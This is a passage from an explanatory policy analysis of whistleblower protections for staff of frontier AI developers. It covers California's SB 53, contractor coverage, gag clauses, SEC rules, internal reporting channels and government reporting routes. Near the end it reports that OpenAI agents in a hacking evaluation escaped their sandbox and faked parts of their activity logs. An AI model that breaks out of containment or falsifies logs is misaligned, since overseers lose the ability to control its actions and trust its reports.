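The bill was much broader in July 2025. The version in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, defined an employee as anyone who performs services for an employer. That included contractors, freelancers, agency workers, unpaid advisers and board members if they were "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing catastrophic risk". A separate clause barred developers from using contracts to stop outside safety firms or their staff from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer. The clause did not forbid retaliation against the firm, so a developer could still have ended the relationship.

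Amendments in early September deleted both provisions. They also repurposed the job test, which in July had determined which contractors counted as employees. A similar test now determined which employees could report a catastrophic risk. In its second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that third parties "such as red-teamers or auditors" had lost their protection. Red-teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

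The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had objected to the July definition. They argued that calling contractors "employees" could cause confusion later about who legally was one, and warned more generally that people might abuse the protections at the expense of trade secrets and reputations. But they also suggested protecting a "covered person", defined to include both employees and contractors, so the legislature could have fixed the labelling problem without removing anyone.

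By September the trade groups were arguing that California shouldn't rewrite whistleblower law for one industry, because existing statutes were enough. They cited, among other laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health or safety, but its whistleblower section is about fraud against shareholders. If anything, the example supports the other side, since a worker who warned of a lawful but dangerous model could not rely on the Act.

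Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version to the Public Press, saying that if too many people had protection, many more might use it unfairly against companies, which had legitimate worries about trade secrets. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrowing "concerning", and Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, was also disappointed. The Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry and that Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended covering contractors, but the panel's report treated this as an open question.

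Nobody has established who asked for the change. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the Public Press that he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff confirmed that he had talked with the trade group TechNet and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

The trade-secret argument is weak here because a contractor who tests a model already has the secrets. The legislature could also have extended the public-records exemption for employees' reports to cover contractors' reports. Gandhi's worry about numbers is more reasonable, but the July text already addressed much of it by covering only contractors who worked on catastrophic risk.

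Some contractors may still qualify as employees. LawAI suggests that a person who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that California defines "employee" broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers, and it advises developers to check that their contractors' practices comply too. These rules may help a contractor who works in the developer's office and takes orders from its managers, but they are unlikely to help a red-teamer whose own firm tests models for several developers. If she reported a concern, a developer could cut off her access or drop her firm, and SB 53 would give her no claim against the developer.

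### Contractors, former staff, applicants and relatives

Other whistleblower laws and proposals cover more people. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers independent contractors and former employees, but according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, its coverage extends no further. The EU Whistleblower Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees.

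| Who is reporting or at risk | SB 53, catastrophic risk | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contractor | No, unless legally an employee | Yes | Yes |
| Former employee | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Job applicant | No | No | Yes, for what she learns while being recruited |
| Employee of an outside testing firm | No | Not against the developer | Usually |
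| Relative of the whistleblower | No | No | Yes, against retaliation at work |

The directive protects many kinds of people, but only if they report breaches of listed EU laws. It covers job applicants, for example, but would not protect an applicant in Paris who reported a danger she learned of at her interview if that danger broke no law.

A statute should expressly cover former employees, because people often speak up after they resign, and a company can still hurt them by suing them, withholding their shares or giving them a bad reference. SB 53 in effect defines a covered employee as someone who is currently responsible for certain risks, and it doesn't mention people who used to be.

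Protecting relatives matters because, as LawAI notes, couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. An engineer might accept the risk to her own job and still keep quiet to protect her husband's. Section 1102.5 forbids employers from punishing an employee because a family member reported a violation, but SB 53's own whistleblower section contains no such rule for reports of catastrophic risk.

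The federal bill's main gap is that it does not cover the staff of independent evaluators, the outside organisations that test a developer's models. Gitau and colleagues, writing for two non-profits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), describe a researcher who discovers that a developer has published only the favourable half of her results. She works for the evaluator, often under an unpaid partnership with the developer, so the developer is neither her employer nor her client. They propose covering anyone whom a developer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information.

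They support this with the history of Sarbanes-Oxley. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the worker worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it also protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

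*Lawson* supports only part of the proposal, because the workers in that case were suing their own employer. A researcher employed by an evaluator mostly has to fear retaliation from the developer. Gitau and colleagues therefore also widen the definition of "employer" to include any entity that can influence the person's work through a written contract. Without that second change, the researcher would be protected only against her own employer, which is less likely to punish her than the developer is.

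### What the contracts forbid

A former researcher who calls his old company reckless on a podcast might breach a non-disparagement agreement even if he discloses no facts. A confidentiality agreement would restrict him only if he revealed company information, but it would apply even if that information described something very dangerous.

Equity makes both promises much easier to enforce. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar rights, which workers earn over several years and can often sell only when the company arranges a sale. If the contract lets the company cancel these rights or exclude someone from a sale, the company can penalize a former employee without going to court, and she has to sue to recover her money. OpenAI's exit agreements relied on this threat until 2024.

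In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors argue that researchers and engineers will probably be the first to know of a serious danger but that "company contracts may prevent them from reporting concerns". At that stage, the bill prohibited only a "rule, regulation, or policy" that stopped such reports. Legislators had added the word "contract" by July, and it remained in the final version.

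A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a qualifying concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It also may not make a contract that prevents the employee from reporting other violations under section 1102.5.

The September amendments also weakened this ban by limiting it to covered employees. The product manager has to rely on section 1102.5, which prohibits a "rule, regulation, or policy" against reporting. Her employer could argue that this excludes contracts, since the legislature would have written "contract" if it had meant to include them. A court might well hold that an agreement every new employee must sign is a policy, but she shouldn't have to be sued to learn whether she is protected.

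The Public Press criticises SB 53 because it doesn't mention companies taking back equity. But the Act forbids retaliation, and cancelling someone's shares because she went to the Attorney General would be retaliation in any ordinary sense. SB 53 would not help her if the company cancelled them because she had criticised it in a newspaper.

### The SEC's rule against impeding reports

Securities law has a stronger rule. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action to impede someone from communicating with the agency's staff about a possible securities law violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such communication.

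The SEC can penalize a company for the wording of a warning alone, without showing that it silenced anyone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering contractor KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without approval from the company's lawyers. The SEC knew of no one who had stayed silent as a result. The rule also applies to private companies, which matters for AI because several leading developers have not been listed on a stock exchange.

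In July 2024 whistleblowers from OpenAI asked the SEC to investigate the company under this rule. They alleged that its agreements required staff to waive federal whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. If this is accurate, the agreements look like a clear breach, since KBR's warning contained a similar consent requirement.

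In the year after the complaint, the SEC announced no case against OpenAI over it. OpenAI says it made corrections, but these don't settle whether the old agreements were unlawful.

Even a successful complaint would have had a limited effect on safety reporting, because the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. It would not protect an employee who warned California's emergency services about a model that the company had described truthfully to investors.

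### When disclosing a trade secret is lawful

A worker with the right to report may still worry about a trade-secret lawsuit, since the best evidence of a danger is often a confidential test result. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) gives workers immunity under federal and state trade secret law for confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, but only if they are made "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

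The section also protects people who disclose trade secrets in court documents filed under seal. It covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, so it gives a freelance red-teamer the same protection as a member of staff.

Suppose the biosecurity tester has a document showing that a model gives expert help with a pathogen. If she sends it confidentially to the Attorney General because she suspects that the company's public statements about the model are unlawfully misleading, she meets all the conditions. She still meets them if the company turns out to have broken no law, because the statute requires only a suspected violation.

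Now suppose the company has said nothing misleading and she suspects no violation, but she sends the document because the danger is catastrophic. SB 53 protects her from retaliation if she meets its test. The federal immunity does not clearly apply, because she isn't reporting a suspected violation of law. She could argue that a trade-secret lawsuit over a report that SB 53 protects would itself be retaliation, or that reporting a danger to the state isn't misappropriation at all. Both arguments are decent, but immunity is meant to protect her without her having to make them.

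If she gives the document to a journalist, she loses the immunity even if she is exposing a crime, because a journalist is not an official or a lawyer and publication is not disclosure in confidence.

The word "solely" is also a problem, because most people who report an AI company will want to prevent harm as well as expose a violation, and the company could argue that this mixed purpose rules out the immunity. The immunity applies to trade secret law and doesn't expressly prevent a claim for breach of contract. A legislator could close most of these gaps by extending the immunity to contract claims and to any disclosure that a whistleblower statute protects and that is made confidentially to a government body.

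### An anti-gag rule for the federal bill

Workers cannot sign away their rights under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so an employer could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure. Gitau and colleagues argue that this protection comes too late for most people. It helps workers who know the contract is unenforceable and are willing to test it, but many others believe the contract and say nothing.

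Their proposal for AIWI and CARMA borrows from Rule 21F-17 and would make it unlawful to "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" protected activity. An employer could break the proposed rule by keeping a confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict such activity", even if it never enforced the agreement. This goes further than SB 53, which prohibits contracts that "prevent" a report. For example, a clause requiring staff to notify the company's lawyers before contacting the government would discourage reports even if it did not prevent them.

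Complying would take companies little effort, though they may object that almost any confidentiality agreement discourages disclosure to some degree. They could add a plain sentence saying that nothing in the agreement restricts reports protected by the Act, and that workers need not tell the company about such reports. Developers could still protect their model weights and research from competitors.

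Enforcement is a more serious problem. Rule 21F-17 works because the SEC can bring a case after just reading a contract. The federal bill as introduced has no civil penalties and relies on workers to bring complaints, but a worker frightened into silence by a contract is unlikely to complain about it. Gitau and colleagues separately propose letting the Labor Department fine companies for retaliation. Congress would need to ensure that this power also covers unlawful contract terms and that the department can use it without waiting for a complaint.

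## Reporting inside the company

Most workers whose contracts leave them free to report seem to tell their employer first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Companies*, a campaign page urging developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites 2021 SEC figures showing that three-quarters of the people who won an SEC award had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports a similar pattern among whistleblowers who came to the press, almost all of whom had tried an official channel without success.

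Both groups consist of people whose employers failed to satisfy them. Someone who got a problem fixed internally had no reason to call the SEC or a newspaper, so these figures can't show how often internal reporting works.

### The process SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees, the staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, can anonymously report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. In January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both the computing and revenue thresholds for a large frontier developer, though others may well have met them since. Illinois's SB 315 contains a similar requirement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

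Suppose the biosecurity tester uses the channel on January 5 to report that a model gives expert help with a pathogen. She can use it as long as she reports in good faith. The company must then update her every month on its investigation and what it has done in response, so she should hear something by early February. Because she is anonymous, a hotline that only takes messages would not be enough. The company needs a way to reply without knowing who she is, such as a web portal that gives her a case number and a password.

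The company must also inform its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Greenberg Traurig says they receive summaries, while Luskin says they receive the disclosures and responses themselves. This matters to the tester because her own wording might identify her. If the directors received their last batch on January 1, they need not see her report until about April 1. By then, a model due for release in mid-January could have been in public use for more than two months.

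The duty to share a report does not apply to an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. But this exception doesn't clearly forbid anyone from showing the accused executive the report, and it doesn't bar the executive from overseeing the investigation. It also doesn't cover reports that accuse nobody. If the tester's report argues only that the model is too dangerous to release, the chief executive who wants to release the model is entitled to read the report.

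### What the Act leaves open

SB 53 does not define "reasonable" or specify who should run the channel. LawAI points out that a company could give the job to its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. A court might well find it unreasonable for executives to handle complaints about themselves. It would be less likely to object to the legal department, since many ordinary companies use theirs this way.

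The Act also lets each company decide whether other staff may use the channel. The product manager who came across the tester's result has no right under SB 53 to use the channel. If the company lets her use it and she reports a violation of law, LawAI expects section 1102.5 to protect her, because the people who run such a channel have authority to investigate violations.

The Act also doesn't expressly stop a company from trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report. It forbids retaliation, but a search through access logs and messages is not obviously retaliation if nobody is punished afterwards. The tester could argue that a process isn't anonymous if the company is free to identify her, and that seems the better reading of "anonymous". Luskin adds that the Act requires the internal process to be anonymous but doesn't spell out any duty of confidentiality, which leaves an employee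 who gives her name in a worse position than one who doesn't. A legislator could fix both problems in a sentence or two, by forbidding attempts to identify anonymous reporters and limiting who may learn the names of those who identify themselves.

### How much an anonymous report reveals

Anonymity protects a reporter less when few people could have written the report. Suppose 12 people know of the pathogen result and a manager doesn't know which of them reported it. If all 12 may use the channel, each has a 1 in 12 chance of being the author, or about 8%. If only four of them are covered employees and the company opens the channel to nobody else, the manager can rule out the other eight, and the chance for each of the four rises to 25%. The company may have a list of the four if it sends covered employees the annual written notice.

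Managers usually know more than this. Suppose one of the four objected to the release in a meeting, and the manager thinks she is three times as likely to have reported as any of the others. The chance that she is the author is then 3 in 6, or 50%. If all 12 people were eligible and the manager had the same suspicion, it would be 3 in 14, or about 21%.

Wider access therefore helps a good deal, but it can't protect someone whose report gives her away. If the report mentions a detail that only she and one colleague knew, her chance rises to 75% whether the company gives access to four people or 12. Her answers to investigators' follow-up questions may reveal more such details. Her colleagues are also at risk, since a manager who guesses wrong may punish one of them instead.

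LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who made a report, especially if only some staff can use the reporting channel. Opening the channel to everyone would be the easiest remedy. An outside operator could also remove identifying details before passing on a report, and warn the whistleblower when it contains a fact that very few people know.

### What the companies' own policies provide

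OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements. Anthropic published its own in December 2025 without a comparable controversy. Google, Meta and xAI have not published their full policies, but all three have described them in surveys by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

| Company | Public policy | Who receives reports | Anonymous reports | Route to the board |
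|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Managers, HR, legal and compliance staff, or a hotline | Yes | Audit Committee sees certain issues |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its safety framework | Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, through an outside provider | No separate channel for complaints about executives, according to the Institute |
| Google DeepMind | Only Google's general code of conduct | Ethics, compliance, legal and HR staff, or an outside party | Yes | Board member or committee can receive reports |
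| Meta | Only a summary in its code of conduct | Planned for AI risks: a governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes | None that the Institute found |
| xAI | No | General counsel, HR or a manager | Yes, with no technical safeguards specified | None mentioned |

All five companies say they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause. They differ more in what they treat as a proper report and how they handle it.

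OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites good-faith "AI Safety Concerns", but only those that "are not being addressed through discussion and collaboration". Asking people to talk to their colleagues first is sensible, but an engineer who has argued her case openly is easy to identify when an anonymous report on the same subject arrives a week later. The policy recognises subtle forms of retaliation, such as managers isolating someone who spoke up, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who wanted to punish her would probably describe the punishment in those terms.

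The earlier version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), told staff they could go to a manager, HR, any member of the legal team or the anonymous Integrity Line. According to OpenAI's summary of the policy, its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle possible violations, and "certain issues" may go to the board's Audit Committee. Transformer objects that the legal team would also have to defend the company against the person reporting. OpenAI told the Institute in 2026 that it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives updates within 30. It had no fixed deadlines in 2025, so the new deadlines may be a response to SB 53's rule on monthly updates.

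When the Institute asked OpenAI which concerns its policy explicitly covers, the company did not select misleading communications about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public. Employees could still report a misleading statement that broke the law. But insiders are best placed to notice problems like misrepresented test results, so a frontier developer's policy should mention them.

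Anthropic's published policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's safety framework. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says this is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because other violations fall under documents that Anthropic has not released. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside provider. Research partners and evaluation organisations also seem to be able to use the channel, which would make it open to more people than SB 53 covers. A 2026 update added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help staff who are unsure and don't want to accuse anyone.

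In a November survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Google reported the most generous policies. It said that it acknowledges concerns within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff may go to the board or regulators if it misses a deadline. Outsiders can't check this because the policies are internal.

Meta told the Institute that it is developing a separate process for AI risks, in which every report would eventually reach its Chief AI Officer, among others. He has the power to fix a problem quickly, but he may also have approved the decision that prompted the report.

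xAI's answers changed within a few months. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that HR oversaw whistleblowing, that management had to approve any investigation, and that staff could not report anonymously. By November the legal and compliance department was in charge, investigators no longer needed approval, and xAI accepted anonymous reports. But the list of concerns that its policy explicitly covered had shrunk. In July it included safety concerns that broke no specific policy, pressure to compromise on safety, and misleading statements about AI. In November only violations of law remained. An xAI engineer worried about a lawful danger had a better process than before and less reason to think she could use it.

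### How outside assessors score the policies

The Institute rates each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It took most of the items from an international standard for whistleblowing systems, International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and the EU Whistleblower Directive, and added some about AI. It relies on public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gives 0 where it has no information. The results from July 2026 follow, with the Future of Life Institute's (2025) overall scores from November 2025 for comparison.

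| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall, July 2026 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Overall, November 2025 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

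The gap between the top four and xAI is large enough to take seriously, but the order of the top three is not reliable. In November the Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta full marks for letting an anonymous reporter and the investigators exchange messages. In July it gave Anthropic full marks and the others 0, although OpenAI had by then promised regular updates, which an anonymous reporter could hardly receive without such a system. This item is worth about a quarter of a point overall, so Google would have come first if the Institute had kept its November scores for the item. Google also received 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it told the Institute that it does so.

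Meta's rise from 2.2 to 4.7 probably reflects better information as much as better protection, because Meta answered the survey in 2026 but not in November 2025. Its score also fits poorly with its conduct, since the Institute notes that Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams. The scores measure what companies have written or claimed, not whether they follow their policies.

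*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and the median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail. An internal report needs to reach someone who can stop a project and whose career doesn't depend on shipping it, and on this evidence most frameworks provide for no such person.

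### Whether employees trust the channels

The AI Whistleblower Initiative interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies. It reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system, and that some suspected reporting would be useless or even a trap. One respondent to its anonymous survey found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider claimed that managers automatically learned which of their staff had attended whistleblowing training.

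These accounts are plausible, and the last describes a serious design error. But the Initiative gives no sample size or percentages and does not explain how it found the participants. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a whistleblower support group, and the Initiative was using the results to campaign for change. The accounts show that some insiders distrust the channels, but not how common that distrust is.

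A newer survey may do better. The AI Whistleblower Initiative designed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The survey has a five-minute core and an optional ten-minute extension on what stops people from speaking up and which channels they would use. The organisers plan to recruit through controlled entry points and to filter out impostors with trivia questions that only an insider could answer.

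Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so the results may not distinguish companies with a trusted channel from those without one. As with an anonymous hotline, gathering anonymous evidence from a small industry also means giving up some anonymity or some certainty about who is responding. The Initiative promises to collect no metadata, yet its listed checks for fake responses include metadata on how people complete the survey.

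### What hotline data from other industries show

The best-known evidence that internal channels work comes from a 2020 study by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies whose staff made more reports tended to face fewer government fines and significant lawsuits, and to pay smaller amounts.

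This finding should reassure directors who take a busy hotline as a sign of a bad company. It doesn't prove that hotlines prevent misconduct, because companies weren't randomly assigned to receive more reports. Well-run companies may both encourage people to speak up and break the law less often. A company that hears about a problem early can also fix it or settle quietly with the people involved before a regulator finds out. Either would reduce fines, but only fixing the problem would make the public safer.

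The results may also not apply well to frontier AI. Fines and lawsuits follow harm or illegality that has already been discovered, whereas a safety team's most serious warnings are about systems that break no law and events that have never happened. A hotline that handles fraud and harassment very well could still have nobody able to judge a report about a model that deceives its monitors.

The Initiative also cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. A third of the companies that had lost money to misconduct had uncovered over 80% of the loss through their whistleblowing channels. EQS sells whistleblowing software, and the companies estimated their own losses, so this figure deserves less weight than the hotline data.

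### Should employees have to report internally first?

Employees have good reasons to try the company first. It can act faster than any government. When agents in OpenAI's test environment set off an alert in June 2026, the on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation within minutes, while a state official would first have had to learn what the evaluation was. Colleagues also understand the systems, and can quickly tell an engineer that she has misread a result or that another team has already fixed the problem. Reporting internally also keeps the company's secrets inside the company. Transformer describes good internal channels as a pressure valve, which gives executives a selfish reason to build them.

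That doesn't mean the law should make internal reporting a condition of protection. After the same alert, an employee who disagreed with the decision to carry on would have had to ask the company to reverse its own decision. If her report goes to the executive who made that decision, or to a lawyer whose job is to protect the company, it may only warn them that she is unhappy.

Raising a concern internally would also expose her early, because the company would have a short list of suspects if a regulator later asked about the same subject. An employee who goes to the regulator first can hope that the company doesn't know anyone has complained. A compulsory internal stage also takes time. Even under Google's stated deadlines, an employee might wait 90 days for an outcome, which is far too long if the model is due for release next week.

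SB 53 handles this well by requiring large developers to build an internal channel while letting employees go straight to the Attorney General or a federal authority, an option LawAI counts among the Act's advantages. That option may also improve the internal channels, since a company that wants to hear about problems first has to persuade its staff that it will listen. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, cite research that companies improve their internal policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. Both campaign for stronger protection, but the incentive is plausible.

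### Signs that a channel is failing

Directors and regulators can't judge a channel by its policy document, and the number of reports is ambiguous by itself. Several warning signs are more useful in combination:

- Nobody reports anything. In a company with thousands of staff and risky products, silence more likely means fear or ignorance than an absence of problems.
- Reports never reach the board, or reach it only after the decision they concern. Directors who learn of a safety dispute from a newspaper should ask what happened to the internal report.
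- The share of anonymous reports keeps rising. This may mean that people are afraid to give their names, though a jump just after the company introduces a more secure system is probably a good sign.
- People who report tend to leave within a year or so, even if nobody has dismissed them.
- Staff don't know where to report, or think that asking would mark them out. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous staff survey and treats 70% agreement with "I can raise safety concerns without fear" as good practice.
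- Investigators close nearly every safety report without changing anything, and the people who reported have no one to appeal to. The Institute gave Google half marks for an appeal process and every other developer 0.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative advises insiders to look for similar evidence before they report, including how the company treated the last person who spoke up and whether fixing the problem would suit its commercial interests. Most insiders have little such evidence. In July 2026 the Institute gave all the companies 0 for measuring how well their reporting systems work. The Initiative cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

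At a small company, publishing a table that shows one safety report in a quarter could start a hunt for the person who made it. Annual totals would reduce that risk, as would giving the detailed figures to a regulator and publishing only broad ranges. Companies may also object to being asked to publish. Karl Koch, the Initiative's founder, told Transformer that one AI company responded to the campaign for published policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

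## Reporting to a government body

An employee can take a concern to the government if her company doesn't address it or she doesn't trust the company to. California's SB 53 protects staff who report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, but it requires companies to report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. An employee who reports to that office instead of the Attorney General may have no protection.

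### A report to California's Attorney General

Suppose the biosecurity tester decides to report her pathogen result to the state before the model's release, though as far as she knows the company has broken no law. She can write to the Attorney General or call the office's whistleblower hotline, which takes complaints about every industry. The hotline predates SB 53, the California law that opened it to reports of catastrophic risk.

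LawAI explains that the Attorney General must refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. This works for a complaint about unpaid wages, which California has an agency to handle, but no state agency licenses or inspects frontier models. The Attorney General's own staff would therefore probably have to judge whether the tester is right. They may also send her report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency.

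SB 53 sets no deadline for any of these steps. Unlike a large developer that receives an internal report, the Attorney General does not have to reply. If the release is ten days away, customers could be using the model before an official has read the whistleblower's report.

The Attorney General's office can demand evidence when it investigates a company. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announces one such demand, which OpenAI received in late September as part of the state's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. If the evidence shows a violation of SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a frontier developer with annual revenue below $500 million could break the law by lying about catastrophic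 risk without facing this penalty.

Insiders are especially useful in disputes about whether a company kept its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. In February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3 Codex model. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". An outside group can compare a company's published framework with its published test results, but an employee may also know what managers decided and what they had read beforehand.

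### Why companies report to a different office

An earlier version of the bill had the Attorney General run incident reporting too, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. There is a reasonable case for separating the two jobs, because OES exists to respond quickly to emergencies and a company may be more candid with an office that can't sue it. But LawAI calls the arrangement unusual, and it can mislead employees about which reports are protected. The table shows whether California law protects a report to each recipient.

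| Who reports, and what | Attorney General | OES | Member of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee, catastrophic risk that breaks no law | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Covered employee, violation of law | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Other employee, catastrophic risk that breaks no law | No | No | No |
| Other employee, violation of law | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The tester would therefore risk her job by giving OES the same warning that she may safely give the Attorney General. OES has a reporting mechanism for the public, but it is for critical safety incidents, most of which require harm that has already occurred. OES must review the incident reports that developers send, but it need not review those from the public.

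The split can also leave contradictory evidence in separate offices. Suppose the company tells OES in its confidential summary that internal use of the model poses little risk, while the tester tells the Attorney General the opposite. SB 53 lets the Attorney General forward the tester's report to OES. It does not expressly let OES send the company's summary to the Attorney General, and it requires OES to restrict the summary to staff who need to know. Legislators could fix this by requiring the two offices to compare what they hold on the same model.

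OES also depends on companies to recognise what they must report. Jonathan Snow, an OES deputy director, told a state hearing on August 10, 2026 that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the breach caused no injury or catastrophic harm, and the Act excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

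The second reason is doubtful. The exclusion covers only deception by a model in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local, citing the independent evaluator METR, reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. If their conduct also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI arguably had a duty to report it. Any employee who reasonably believed the company had this duty could have reported its silence to either office as a violation of law.

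### What "federal authority" may leave out

SB 53 also protects covered employees who report to a "federal authority", a term it does not define. The FBI clearly qualifies. LawAI doubts that a member of Congress does, and Luskin raises the same doubt in Tech Policy Press. An individual senator can't order a company to do anything, so an employer could argue that a senator is not an "authority". The Act's instruction to read it liberally favours the employee, but no court has considered whether the term covers a member of Congress, so an employee who relied on that reading would be risking her job.

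Employees are safer reporting to a congressional committee that is holding a formal inquiry. Section 1102.5 protects employees who give information to "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry", but only if the information concerns a violation of law.

Luskin also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This matters less, because the Act has the Attorney General report to California's legislature, which suggests it means the state official, and the US Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway.

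It is harder to find a federal office that could act on the report. LawAI observes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could look into a false safety claim. Duball wrote in October 2026 that the commission's inquiry into OpenAI and other developers seemed likely to escalate (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). But the commission would be a poor choice for the tester if her company had described the model truthfully.

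Staff who work on government projects face a further limit, because SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract forbade discussing a model with state officials, the developer could argue that the contract overrides an employee's right to go to California's Attorney General. The employee might avoid the conflict by reporting to the federal agency that signed the contract, but that agency may itself be pressing for the model.

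### Protecting the reporter's identity

Section 1102.7 of California's Labor Code, which created the state's whistleblower hotline, requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review of the call. The duty does not clearly extend to later stages, when investigators start questioning the company and the caller is most exposed. LawAI criticises California's government channels for having no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality, which is slightly too harsh on the hotline.

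The public-records exemption keeps journalists and company lawyers from obtaining the tester's report, but it does not mention reports by employees who aren't covered. If a product manager reported a misleading safety statement under section 1102.5, the state would need another ground for withholding her report, such as the general exemption for investigative files.

SB 53 protects companies' information more strictly than employees' names. OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to a developer's reports on internal use, but no such rule covers a whistleblower's report. Officials must consider certain risks before they forward her report, but the risk that someone will identify her is not among them. The legislature evidently knew how to write such a protection, because the Attorney General's annual report must leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's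 confidentiality.

A short amendment could require officials to get an employee's consent before revealing her identity outside the office, and to warn her if a court orders them to reveal it. Officials should also discuss with her which facts would identify her. For example, if only two people knew about a test result, an investigator who asks the company for that specific result has nearly identified the source.

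### What the state can do when the company has broken no law

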